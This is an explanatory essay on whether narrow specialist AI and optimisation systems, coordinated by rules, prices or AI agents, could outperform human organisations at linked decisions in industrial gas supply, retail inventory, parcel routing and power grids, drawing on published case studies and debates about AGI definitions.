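# Could narrow specialist AI systems add up to superhuman joint decisions across business, supply chains and infrastructure?

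## What the question asks

Firms, utilities and governments already hand many decisions to software that does one thing. One program sets how much stock a warehouse orders, and another picks the power stations that will run tomorrow. Each is a narrow specialist system, which makes one kind of decision and has to be rebuilt or retrained before it can make another. Researchers in AI and in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and scheduling, have not settled whether such systems, joined together, could make the linked decisions of a business, a supply chain or a power grid better than the best human organisations do. Some people think this would take a single, far more versatile AI. Others doubt that either approach would work.

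### One company, four linked decisions

An industrial gas company illustrates what "linked" means. Its plants cool air until they can separate it into liquid oxygen, nitrogen and argon. The air is free, so electricity makes up most of the variable cost of running a plant. The liquids stay in tanks until tanker trucks carry them to customers. The company often monitors the customers' tanks itself and decides when to refill them. It therefore has to repeatedly decide on production, stock, freight and electricity use. Suppose a different team handles each of these, using its own program.

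That supposition is close to how industry works. *End-to-End Supply Chain Planning in the Paper Industry Via Column Generation* (2026) reports that paper makers still often plan important steps one after another, even though production, roll trimming, truck loading and transport all depend on each other.

*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the kind of program that could handle the electricity side of the gas business. Such a program picks the operating mode and output of each plant for every hour of a week. Its objective, the quantity it is designed to minimise or maximise, is operating cost at the going electricity prices. Its constraints, the limits that any acceptable plan must respect, include daily production targets set outside the program. The gas company Linde advertises a similar tool, PowerOptimizer,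 which it says uses AI to adjust plant operation as electricity prices change. A routing program for the trucks would instead have freight cost as its objective, with truck capacity and maximum trip length among its constraints, and neither program would include the other's costs.

The cheapest set of truck routes depends on which plant made the gas. This is an example of coupling, the degree to which the best decision in one domain depends on what someone decides in another. Physical equipment affects how strong it is. A large tank at the plant weakens the coupling between production and freight, because the plant can run when power is cheap and the trucks can leave whenever customers need them. With a small tank, the production and delivery schedules have to match.

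The separate optimum is what the company gets when each team optimises its own part and takes the others' plans as given. The joint optimum is the best result it could get by choosing all the linked decisions together. The joint optimum never has a higher total cost, because any workable set of separate plans is also one of the options in the joint choice. Its cost may not be lower either, and without coupling between the parts the two optima are the same.

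*Multiscale Production Routing in Industrial Gas Supply Chains*, by Zhang, Sundaramoorthy and colleagues, works through a real case from the gas company Praxair, with 2 plants, about 240 customers, 20 trucks and a planning period of four weeks. One plant buys power at a market price that changes through the day, and the other pays a constant price that is nearly always higher. More of the customers are close to the plant with expensive power, so the best plan found makes more there than two simpler planning methods would, and leaves some of the other plant's capacity idle. If the total cost under the simplest method is 100, production cost rises from 45.7 to 46.9 and freight cost falls from 54.3 to 44.4. A team responsible only for the electricity bill would instead move as much production as possible to the plant with cheaper power.

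The plan is only the best that the method found in an hour of computing, and the method cannot guarantee a true joint optimum. The simpler methods were also partly joint, since they used a rough estimate of trucking to plan production and worked out the routes afterwards. In *Assessing the Benefits of Production-Distribution Coordination in an Industrial Gases Supply Chain*, Gupta, Grossmann and colleagues compare joint planning with a more separate approach, in which one program sets production from a forecast of what the trucks will collect and another then has to deliver whatever the plants have made. They also distinguish coordinating plants with one another from coordinating production with delivery at each plant. A company can do either without the other, but on small examples they found potential savings from doing both.

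### Narrow and general

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed the scale usually cited for the words "narrow" and "general". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale rates systems on breadth and performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, up to "superhuman", better than every human. A system can rate high on one and low on the other. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. The paper classed the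 chatbots of 2023 as general and emerging.

A gas company's scheduling program belongs in the narrow column. Its level of performance is harder to state because there is no obvious distribution of human schedulers in which to locate the 90th percentile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with the scale as a whole, arguing that the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification. Google DeepMind's sequel, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing efforts to measure progress lack robust comparisons with human performance.

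Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from generality, so a system can be general on their scale and still do nothing until a person asks. A general agent is a single AI system that can also pursue goals in many domains, including some it wasn't specifically trained for.

Some researchers reject the two-way split between narrow and general AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, records their objection and the five levels they propose instead. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that even humans are not general. They note that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, and they would rather measure how fast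 a system adapts to a new task. Much of this disagreement is about the word "general", but the speed of adaptation also matters for the gas company. If turning a stock-ordering system into a freight planner takes a year of engineering, the system is narrow for its owner's purposes, whereas the label hardly matters if the change takes an hour.

Joining the specialists together creates a worse difficulty. Composition means joining several systems so that the whole does what no part can do alone. It needs a coordinator, which passes information, tasks or prices between the parts. The coordinator can be a fixed rule, a market, a person or an AI model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent coordinating a financial report. It sends one agent to search for market news and company filings, has another extract the key figures from the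 filings, gives those figures to an agent that can run code, and then writes up the result. The group can produce a financial analysis that none of its members could have produced alone.

The coordinator in such a set-up is usually a large language model, a program that learned from an enormous body of text and can respond to requests on almost any subject. It belongs in the general column of Morris and colleagues' scale, though perhaps at a modest level. So people who think specialists are enough and people who think a general agent is necessary can both cite the same system as support. Tomašev and colleagues also apply the word "general" to the whole network. They argue that a network whose members are all below AGI could amount to a "patchwork AGI" if it routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, across enough domains.

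Labelling each part separately, including the coordinator, removes some of the confusion. It also suggests testing the system with a fixed rule in place of the language model that coordinates the specialists. If the system performs nearly as well, its performance came mostly from the specialists.

Human involvement also makes the labels harder to apply. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it hired humans for narrow jobs, as long as machines alone set the objectives and did the coordinating. Many companies do the reverse, using programs for the narrow jobs and human planners to reconcile the results. Good joint decisions in those companies are largely the planners' achievement.

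### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" needs a baseline, meaning whatever one compares the system's result with. At least four are in use, and they are far apart.

On the Levels of AGI scale, a system is superhuman if it outperforms every individual person. Comparing AI with individuals works well for chess and protein structure prediction, but badly for supply chains, which no one plans alone.

A team can be much better than any of its members. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) illustrate this with an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence*. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. The product needs both skills, so a worker's or firm's rating is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which one weak skill pulls down sharply. A coder or writer alone rates 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and rates 5. An AI that scored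 4 at both, a number chosen only for illustration, would rate 4, more than twice as high as any human in the model. But a firm made up of its copies would produce a fifth less per member than a mixed human firm of the same size that coordinates equally well.

An organisation adds coordination to a team. The same model includes two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing and would come last in any individual test. When one of them joins each of two six-person firms, total output rises from 165.3 to 182.0. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of real firms, but they show how an AI could top every individual test and still lose to a well-run company. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines its terms using this distinction. It compares AGI with one median human and reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that beats large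 groups of experts at virtually everything. Its hypothetical example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, so human performance keeps changing. That is sensible for a definition of superintelligence, but it sets far too low a bar for a planning system proposed for next year, which should be compared with the organisation using the optimisation software it already runs. Morris and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. If people now drive with electronic safety aids, a driver without them is the wrong comparison.

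The Praxair case shows how a system can outperform an individual but not an organisation with its software. The simplest of the three methods takes 218 seconds to plan four weeks of production at both plants and deliveries to some 240 customers. A separate tool then draws the routes. A planner with pencil and paper probably could not find a cheaper plan, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Yet the plan costs nearly 10 per cent more than the one from the best method, so a company already using the best method would lose money by switching. The best method's saving also depends on the baseline. It saves 8.7 per cent against the simplest method, but 2.4 per cent against a middle one whose only refinement is a fixed charge for each customer visit.

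A company or utility deciding whether to change anything needs to know how the AI systems compare with the software it already uses. Claims about superhuman AI mostly rest on easier comparisons.

### Three questions in one

Even with the baseline settled, the title question bundles together three others, which call for different kinds of evidence.

One issue is whether specialist systems can together cover all the decisions a company has to make. The gas company can get one program for its power use and another for its trucks. It also has to decide what to do when a large customer hints at leaving, or when a new plant needs a permit. It is less clear that any specialist system covers those decisions, or that anyone could build one that did.

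Part of the question is what must join the specialist systems. The Praxair researchers wrote a single model that covered both production and routing, and to do that they had to know beforehand that the distance to customers mattered as much as the price of power. Their result is evidence that deciding the two together works better than deciding them separately. It does not show whether existing production and routing systems could have found the same plan by exchanging messages, or what sort of coordinator they would have needed.

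The gain from a joint plan also has to be worth having. A joint plan can save very little where the decisions have little effect on one another, and it can create extra work that its objective doesn't count. In the Praxair case, the best plan would have about seven customers a day receiving gas from a different plant than usual, which someone would have to arrange. The simplest method would have moved 24. Whether a saving of 2.4 per cent justifies that work depends on the size of the bill.

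Views on this question fall into three broad camps. One holds that good specialists and a suitable coordinator, perhaps as simple as a rule or a price, are enough, and that no part of the system needs to be general. Another holds that joining the specialists takes a general agent, because working out which decisions depend on which, and doing it again whenever circumstances change, is itself a general task. The third doubts both, because much of the necessary knowledge is held by people who cannot or will not pass it on, and because the parties to a large decision want different things. A gas company, its customers and the operator of the local power grid, for example, do not share a single total cost to bring down, as Praxair had.

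## The specialist systems in use and where each one stops

Retailers, parcel companies and grid operators have used specialist systems for years, and most of these systems reach decisions in much the same way. One program forecasts an uncertain quantity, such as next week's sales. The forecast goes into an optimisation model, in which analysts have already set out the objective, the available choices and the limits on them. A program called a solver then searches for the best choice. Somebody approves or changes the result, and other software carries it out by sending a purchase order to a supplier or a list of stops to a driver.

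### From forecast to order

A simple rule for ordering stock shows the first steps. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, a paper from Amazon, start from a forecast of the whole range of possible demand for a product. The rule weighs the profit on a missed sale against the cost of tying up money in a unit that hasn't sold yet. If p is the selling price, c the purchase cost and γ the present value of a dollar that arrives one period later, the retailer should hold enough stock to meet demand with this probability:

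$$\frac{p-c}{(p-c)+c(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose a product sells for $10 and costs $6, and γ is 0.99. A missed sale loses $4 and an unsold unit costs 6 cents for the period, so the fraction is 4/4.06, or about 0.985. If 140 units would cover demand 98.5 per cent of the time, and the retailer has 90 in the warehouse or on the way, it orders 50 more.

The formula gives the answer directly, so this case needs no solver. It may not need much human approval either. Amazon says it forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day, and at that volume staff can look only at the exceptions. A smaller operation can have a person review its orders. In *Flowr*, a system for supermarket chains, an AI agent drafts the purchase orders and a supervisor approves them. During one test of *Flowr* (2026), the agent flagged two products whose forecasts were too uncertain to order without a human check.

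This arrangement is called "predict, then optimise", and its weak point is the handover between the two steps. A forecast that is accurate on average may be poor at the 98.5th percentile, the only part the order above depends on. The review *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) covers several ways to link the steps more closely. One is to train a neural network to make decisions directly from the data, without a separate forecast.

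### Ordering stock at Amazon and Alibaba

Madeka and colleagues took that route. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to make a series of decisions from their results. Experimenting with real stock would have been expensive, so they replayed Amazon's sales history instead, assuming that demand, prices and delivery times would have been the same whatever Amazon had ordered. The history leaves out sales that Amazon missed when it ran out of stock, so they estimated those from the number of people who had viewed the product's page. They then tested the network on 19 weeks of history that it had not trained on. It earned 79 per cent of what a buyer with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. A version of the rule above that allows for delivery times earned 65 per cent.

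They also ran a live test, randomly dividing 10,000 products between the network and Amazon's existing system for 26 weeks. The network held about 12 per cent less stock, with a margin of error of 6 points, and revenue did not detectably change. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, put the cut in stock at 15.2 per cent for the same trial. They found no significant change in sales income minus the cost of purchases, which the network had been trained to raise.

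One likely reason is that the replay assumed suppliers sent every order in full and in a single shipment, while real suppliers often send only part of an order or split it across shipments. Andaz and colleagues trained a new network on a more realistic replay and ran two more live trials. Income net of purchases rose by 3.5 per cent in one and 2.7 per cent in the other, and this time stock rose too, by 11.1 and 3.3 per cent.

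These trials are the strongest evidence in this section because they were randomised and compared the new network with the software Amazon already used. They also suggest some caution about simulations. The network had beaten a standard ordering rule by almost 18 per cent on replayed history, but Amazon's production system may have been better than that rule, which would explain part of the difference between the simulated and trial results.

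The network orders each product separately and takes the selling price as given, since Amazon often has to match its competitors. A fixed rule then adjusts the orders to meet suppliers' minimum quantities. The network in these trials also could not account for two products needing the same shelf. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024) describe the usual remedy in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*. It is a shadow price, meaning the gain in the objective from one more unit of a shared, limited resource. As a warehouse fills, the shadow price of space rises and the ordering program buys less. The researchers trained a second network to forecast these prices, but tested it only on past data. Building or renting more space is a separate decision.

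Alibaba has published the more complete roll-out. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, report that by October 2025 a single network was setting the orders for every product Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. An earlier version had needed a separate model for each group of similar products. The new network handles all these products but makes only one kind of decision. Somebody at Alibaba also has to decide how to weigh empty shelves against goods that sit unsold for weeks.

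It is less clear what Amazon uses now. Xie and colleagues say that it has adopted its version of the method, but also that the large retailers keep many details confidential. The more recent *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) applies Amazon's training method to textbook problems such as perishable goods and choosing between two suppliers.

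### Delivery routes at UPS

The parcel company UPS uses a program called ORION to order each driver's daily stops. A driver has about 160 customers a day, far too many for a program to compare every possible order. ORION uses a metaheuristic, a search method that keeps improving good routes but isn't guaranteed to find the best one (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017, *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*). The program also keeps routes fairly similar from day to day.

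Some of ORION's advice looks wrong to drivers. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a case in which ORION calculated that returning to an area later in the day was cheaper than making some extra stops there straight away. UPS had to change its management practices substantially before drivers and executives would accept the system.

Holland and colleagues put the cost of building and deploying ORION at more than $295 million and the expected saving at $300 million to $400 million a year. The saving is an estimate by UPS staff and seems to come from two company figures. UPS says in FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* that the typical route became 6 to 8 miles shorter. It also values cutting one mile a day from every driver's route at $50 million a year, and multiplying the two gives $300 million to $400 million. The estimate therefore depends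 on how UPS measured the miles and what it thinks a mile costs, and neither figure comes from a randomised comparison like Amazon's.

ORION, UPS's routing system, puts each driver's parcels in delivery order after UPS has assigned them to that driver, according to *UPS On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION) Project*, a page by INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research. ORION as described there could not move a parcel to another driver's van, even if delivering it from that van would be cheaper. Since finishing the roll-out to its 55,000 US drivers, UPS has added a navigation tool that turns the routes into turn-by-turn directions, but this tool doesn't reassign parcels between drivers either.

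### Power stations and cooling plant

Each day, a grid operator has to decide which power stations will run the next day and at what output, a problem called unit commitment. The operator cannot decide each hour separately, because a plant that takes many hours to start may be worth running overnight at a loss so that it is available for the morning peak. Even for a single hour, 100 plants have more than 10^30 possible combinations of on and off.

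Operators in the United States use mixed-integer programming, in which some variables can take only whole-number values, here 1 for on and 0 for off. The solver first allows plants to be partly on, which makes the problem much easier and gives a cost that no real plan can beat. It then splits the problem into two versions, one with a certain plant on and one with it off, and keeps splitting. It drops any version that cannot contain a cheaper plan than the best one found so far. When the solver stops, the operator has a limit on how much cheaper any other plan could be, which UPS cannot get from ORION's method.

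For years this method couldn't find good plans in the time available, and the industry had given up on it, according to staff at the US energy regulator, FERC (2011). Solvers improved, and after a conference in 1999 PJM, which runs the grid and power market in part of the eastern United States, tried the method on its day-ahead market alongside its existing software. The new plans cost about $60 million a year less. PJM adopted the method in 2004, and Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018), in *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*, describe how other US operators did the same.

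The older software is relevant to the dispute over specialists because it used a form of decomposition, which means solving a large problem as smaller ones that exchange prices or quantities. It set a price for power in each hour, worked out how each plant should respond to that price, and then repaired the combined plan. PJM saved money by replacing it with one joint calculation, but the $60 million figure compares two particular pieces of software, so it does not show that decomposition has to cost that much.

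Unit commitment covers only the plants whose owners let the operator schedule them. An owner can instead "self-commit" a plant, which then runs whether or not the market price covers its costs. The trade publication Utility Dive reports a 2018 estimate by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that inefficient self-commitment cost customers in four US markets up to $1 billion a year. This estimate covers a larger area and a later period than PJM's figure. Even so, owners' decisions to self-commit may matter more than the choice of solver.

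Cooling a building is a smaller problem, and software can do it with very little human approval. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes one approach for data centres. The controller makes random but safe changes to fan speeds and water flow to learn how they affect the temperature. It then repeatedly picks the settings that its model predicts will cost least.

DeepMind and Google first worked on cooling Google's own data centres, then extended the work to other buildings. They ran live experiments at two sites with the building-controls company Trane, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. Two sites are too few to say what a typical building would save. The controller works within temperature and equipment limits that engineers set. In a data centre, the amount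 of heat to remove depends on how much computing the servers do, and scheduling that computing is a separate decision from controlling the cooling.

### How companies join the systems

Between one specialist system and the next there is usually a meeting, a price or a fixed rule.

Many manufacturers and retailers hold a monthly round of meetings called sales and operations planning. Sales staff bring an updated forecast, production and purchasing staff work out how much of it they can supply, and finance staff estimate the cost of each option. Senior managers then settle any remaining disagreements, and the result becomes the plan that each department's software has to meet. For the industrial gas company, these meetings could decide how much oxygen each plant should make in March, but they could not react to a jump in the price of electricity on a Tuesday afternoon.

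A transfer price is what one division of a company charges another. It lets the divisions make decisions between meetings, but it can easily be wrong. Suppose the gas company's plant has a small tank, and an extra tonne costs $50 to make at night and $110 on a hot afternoon. The sales division pays the plant $80 a tonne at any hour. It will accept an afternoon order at $90 a tonne, which loses the company $20 a tonne, and turn down a night-time order at $70, which would have made the company $20 a tonne. An hourly transfer price would fix both mistakes, but somebody would have to calculate it and the sales division would have to be able to use it.

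Most day-to-day coordination happens through rules in enterprise software, the shared system where a company keeps its orders, stock and accounts. A rule might reorder a part when fewer than 500 are left, send any purchase above $50,000 to a manager, or block changes to the next two weeks of production. Such rules are cheap and predictable, but they go out of date. Someone may have chosen the 500 when the supplier was closer or demand was lower.

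Some of this joining is now automatic. *Consensus Planning with Primal, Dual, and Proximal Agents* (Maggiar and Mahoney, 2024) describes a method from Amazon for coordinating large existing systems that the company cannot modify at will. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) sets out the basic version, in which a central program sends each system a proposed plan and a set of prices, each system returns its own best plan, and the central program adjusts the proposal and the prices until the plans match. The method combines systems without a general agent, but engineers first have to decide which systems take part and which quantities must match.

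Bergemann and colleagues say that the method has worked inside a retailer, where departments have no choice about taking part. Suppliers can refuse or misstate their costs, so the researchers propose payments that would make honesty worthwhile. Their case for these payments is so far theoretical. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024) notes that coordinating a whole chain of companies still takes manual work, because each company has its own interests and somebody has to get them to agree even on basics such as order quantities.

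### AI agents in freight and retail

Since 2025 companies have also begun to use AI agents to fill gaps between their older systems. The freight company C.H. Robinson, which arranges transport for about 75,000 customers, has published the most figures. C.H. Robinson (2026) says it uses hundreds of connected agents for work such as quoting prices, entering orders and booking appointments, and that a separate planning system coordinates them. The agents take 32 seconds to quote a price and 90 seconds to enter an order. Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* reports that an emailed order once took four hours and that the agents have handled more than 3 million shipping tasks.

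These numbers show that the agents get through a lot of clerical work quickly, but not that the decisions got better. A quote produced in 32 seconds may still be too high to win the customer or too low to make a profit.

Other figures from the company come closer to measuring decisions. It found that, among truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026, those whose orders and appointments AI handled moved to market 11 per cent faster on average, with 7 per cent better on-time pickup. But C.H. Robinson did the analysis itself and does not describe a randomised comparison. If the AI agents got simpler shipments or customers with tidier paperwork, some of the difference would have appeared without the agents.

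The missed pickups are a clearer case. When a truck fails to collect part of a shared load, someone has to find out why and decide what to do next. In January 2026 C.H. Robinson said that AI agents now make 95 per cent of these checks, which saves over 350 hours of manual work a day. It also says that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42 per cent. The hours saved are clerical work, but carriers and customers would notice fewer return trips. For that fall, though, the company gives only its own before-and-after figure. Its logistics staff still train the agents and supply the knowledge of unusual situations.

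Walmart's statements mix older kinds of automation with new AI agents. Walmart (2025) describes a system called Self-Healing Inventory, which detects when stores have too much or too little of a product and redirects stock without waiting for a person. PYMNTS's *Walmart Extends US Supply Chain Changes to Global Operations* repeats the company's claim that this has saved more than $55 million, but gives no baseline for the saving. The AI agents in the same announcement have a more modest role, answering staff questions, such as which items a delivery was short of, and recommending a next step. On a later page, Walmart says that agents help with decisions from where to keep stock to how to coordinate delivery, but it gives no measured results. Retail Brew reported that Walmart executive John Furner told staff and reporters "it's early" for agents in operations.

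The Chinese retailer JD.com has put a planning assistant based on a large language model into its supply chain. According to *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025), the assistant works out what a planner is asking for, divides the job into tasks and corrects the plan as results come in. The paper's figure of more than 10 million products is the size of JD.com's supply chain, not the number of decisions the assistant improved.

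Companies have little reason to publicise disappointing pilots, so the reasons for failure tend to come out in papers about the fix. Xie and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning had given mixed results in stock ordering because its performance depended heavily on settings that took a long time to tune, and because its orders were hard to interpret. They improved it with an old idea from inventory theory. The network chooses a target stock level and the order makes up the shortfall, which discourages large orders when the warehouse is already full. Language models have a similar problem in simulated supply chains, where *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes erratic orders that vary from run to run and carry a risk of severe losses. It explores further training on ordering alone as a remedy, which would bring the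 general model closer to a specialist.

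## The view that specialists joined together are enough

People who hold this view often start from how companies work. No single airline employee can fly the planes, repair the engines, set the fares and negotiate the fuel contracts, yet the airline does all of these. Division of labour gives organisations abilities that none of their members has, and it might do the same for groups of specialist AI systems.

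### Drexler's services

The most developed version of the argument is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected very advanced AI to resemble a large collection of services, and he called the full collection "comprehensive AI services". AI safety researchers had mostly pictured a single agent pursuing its own goals.

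A service performs a bounded task. It takes a certain kind of input, uses a limited amount of time and computing power, returns a result and stops. His main example is translation. A very good translation system might need to draw on chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use them only to translate. Some services would therefore be much broader than the gas company's routing program, which contains only distances, trucks and tanks.

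Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a 2019 blog post, uses physical machines to explain the idea. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body can.

Larger services would call on smaller ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions already needs separate components for vision, planning and speech. A single agent with the same range of abilities would still need all of these components, plus a way to coordinate them. Drexler thinks enclosing them in one agent gains nothing and makes them harder to test.

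No fixed collection of services could cover everything a company might want, so he adds services that develop new ones. When no existing system can handle a request, some services would interpret it and ask for clarification, others would design, build and test a new system, and others would monitor and upgrade it. Meeting every demand requires a general ability to add new abilities, but in his scheme this belongs to the whole pool of development services, so no single service needs every ability.

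He pictures all possible tasks laid out on a map, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the map, and a request goes to the nearest service. If a request falls in a gap, the development services build a new service to cover it, which is slow and expensive the first time. The matching uses ordinary technology. To recommend products, Alibaba was already using an algorithm that could find the 100 closest matches among more than 10 million items in milliseconds.

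A weakness of the map for joint decisions is that it places tasks by how similar they are, not by how strongly they are coupled. Scheduling a gas plant and routing trucks are quite different tasks, so their tiles would be far apart however much each affected the other. A request for cheaper deliveries would go to the routing service even if moving production might save more, and some other service would have to identify that option.

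Slate Star Codex raises the further doubt that some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people handle them with common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler agrees that such tasks may need systems that can reason across domains and learn as they go, but he would still call this a service. That makes his position harder to refute, but also less helpful to anyone hoping to manage with narrow systems. He writes that the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services means much the same as the "general" in AGI, but he denies that the generality has to reside in one agent.

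Part of the development service now exists. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its language model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Drexler could fairly call that a development service, but it comes from one general model rather than a pool of narrower ones. The main objection to his picture is now that such models learn broadly first and take on particular tasks afterwards, and he has since replied to it.

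### A network nobody designed

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's work as a precedent for their patchwork AGI hypothesis, but they are more concerned with what could happen without a plan. Many companies are deploying AI agents with different tools and skills, and these agents are starting to interact. An agent could pass a task to whichever other agent is best at it or has the right tools. If none is good enough, the agents could split the task up, restate it or work on it together. General ability might then appear in the network before any single model has it.

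This is more likely if individual models have large gaps in their skills. As evidence, the researchers cite a finding that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. That finding is already out of date. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. This does not show that the gaps have closed outside software, but a network now has less to make up for.

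Agents also need a common way to find and contact one another. The Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents send one another tasks and messages. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as any improvement in the agents' skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will continue to have few connections. The researchers also expect a delay like the one that followed electricity and computers, when companies spent heavily on reorganising before their measured productivity rose.

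A protocol can deliver a message without ensuring that both sides interpret it the same way. Suppose the gas plant's program reports that 40 tonnes of oxygen are "available" on Tuesday, including what the plant will make that afternoon. If the routing program sends the trucks at dawn, they will come back half empty even though the message was delivered correctly.

The economic case for specialists is that the best general models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will pick cheaper systems that are good enough. Suppose a general model costs 20 cents per customer query, a specialist costs 2 cents, and a coordinator that chooses between them costs 1 cent. If the specialist can handle 95 per cent of queries and the general model takes the rest, the average cost falls to 3.9 cents. But if the coordinator sends 2 per cent of queries to the wrong system, and each mistake costs $10 to fix,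 the average rises by 20 cents to 23.9 cents, and it would be cheaper to use the general model for everything.

The argument therefore works best where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. It also supports using general models less often rather than abandoning them, since the company in this example still needs one for the remaining 5 per cent. If general models get cheaper, the possible saving shrinks and the harm from choosing the wrong model matters more. The researchers expect specialists to keep a slight price advantage even then.

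### Which part of the financial report is narrow?

In Tomašev and colleagues' example, three agents and a coordinator produce a financial report. None of the four is obviously a narrow specialist system.

The search agent has a search tool and the analysis agent can run code. The agent that reads the filings specialises in documents, possibly through extra training or possibly just through its instructions. The researchers mention that agents in a network may be copies of one base model, and that the software around a model, which supplies its tools and sets the order of its steps, can make it a specialist in practice. If all four agents run on the same language model, the search agent could do the trend analysis once it was allowed to run code, without being rebuilt or retrained. The gas company's routing program, by contrast, could not analyse a company's accounts whatever tools it had.

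On that reading, the example shows general models doing narrow jobs. The search engine is a better candidate for a narrow system, but it does not decide what goes into the report. Using several agents can still help, because a model can only handle so much text at once and agents can work in parallel. But both reasons would apply just as well if every agent were fully general.

Tomašev and colleagues expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting aims, which should make them easier to coordinate, but the copies may also share the same blind spots. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that varied teams of AI agents would search more widely than a single model and be slower to settle on a wrong answer. They give the example of stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on excess acid for decades while a few researchers pursued the correct explanation,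 a bacterial infection. Their argument is about scientific breakthroughs. Similar disagreement might help a company choose where to build its next plant, but it would be much less useful for planning tomorrow's deliveries.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly if somebody introduced a coordinator that was better at dividing up tasks and finding the right agents for them. Arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a task has ten steps, and sending any one of them to the wrong agent ruins the result. If its mistakes are independent, a coordinator that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time will complete about 11 per cent of such tasks, and one that chooses correctly 97 per cent of the time will complete about 74 per cent. The specialists are the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from the coordinator, which is a problem for the view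 that the specialists are what matters. The researchers also consider networks with no central coordinator, in which agents find each other and buy the skills they lack, but then each agent has to be a good judge of what the others can do.

### Finite resources and the No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, prefer specialists for a more basic reason. Computing power, memory and time are limited, so a system that uses them all on one task should do that task better than a system that divides them among many. They don't expect the best AI for predicting protein shapes to also be the best at folding laundry.

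They support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It applies to programs that look for a good option by trying one after another. Imagine every possible way of assigning results to the options, and average a program's performance over all of them, giving each the same weight. Any two programs that never try the same option twice will then do equally well. In symbols, for programs *a*₁ and *a*₂ and any sequence of results *d* that they might see in *m* tries:

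$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here *f* stands for one assignment of results to options, and the sum covers every possible assignment.

Suppose a gas plant can run at a low, medium or high level, and each level is either cheap or expensive per tonne, which gives eight cases. One program tries low and then medium, while another tries low and then high. Each finds a cheap level in six of the eight cases, so they do equally well on average, as the theorem implies.

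Real plants are more regular than that. If the medium level always resembles at least one of its neighbours in cost, it is never the only cheap level or the only expensive one. This rules out two cases, so the programs are no longer equal.

| Levels tried | Finds a cheap level, all 8 cases | Finds a cheap level, 6 regular cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then medium | 6 | 4 |
| Low, then high | 6 | 5 |

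Trying the two ends is now better, and would be for any plant with the same regularity, whatever it makes. So the theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, most of which have no pattern, but not one that works well for production, freight and electricity, which have a lot in common. The same solver can already schedule power stations and plan truck loads once somebody has written each problem in the right form.

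Goldfeder and colleagues first use the theorem to object to definitions of AGI that cover anything a computer could calculate, and that objection is fair. The theorem gives much weaker support to their later claim that specialised systems will win in practice.

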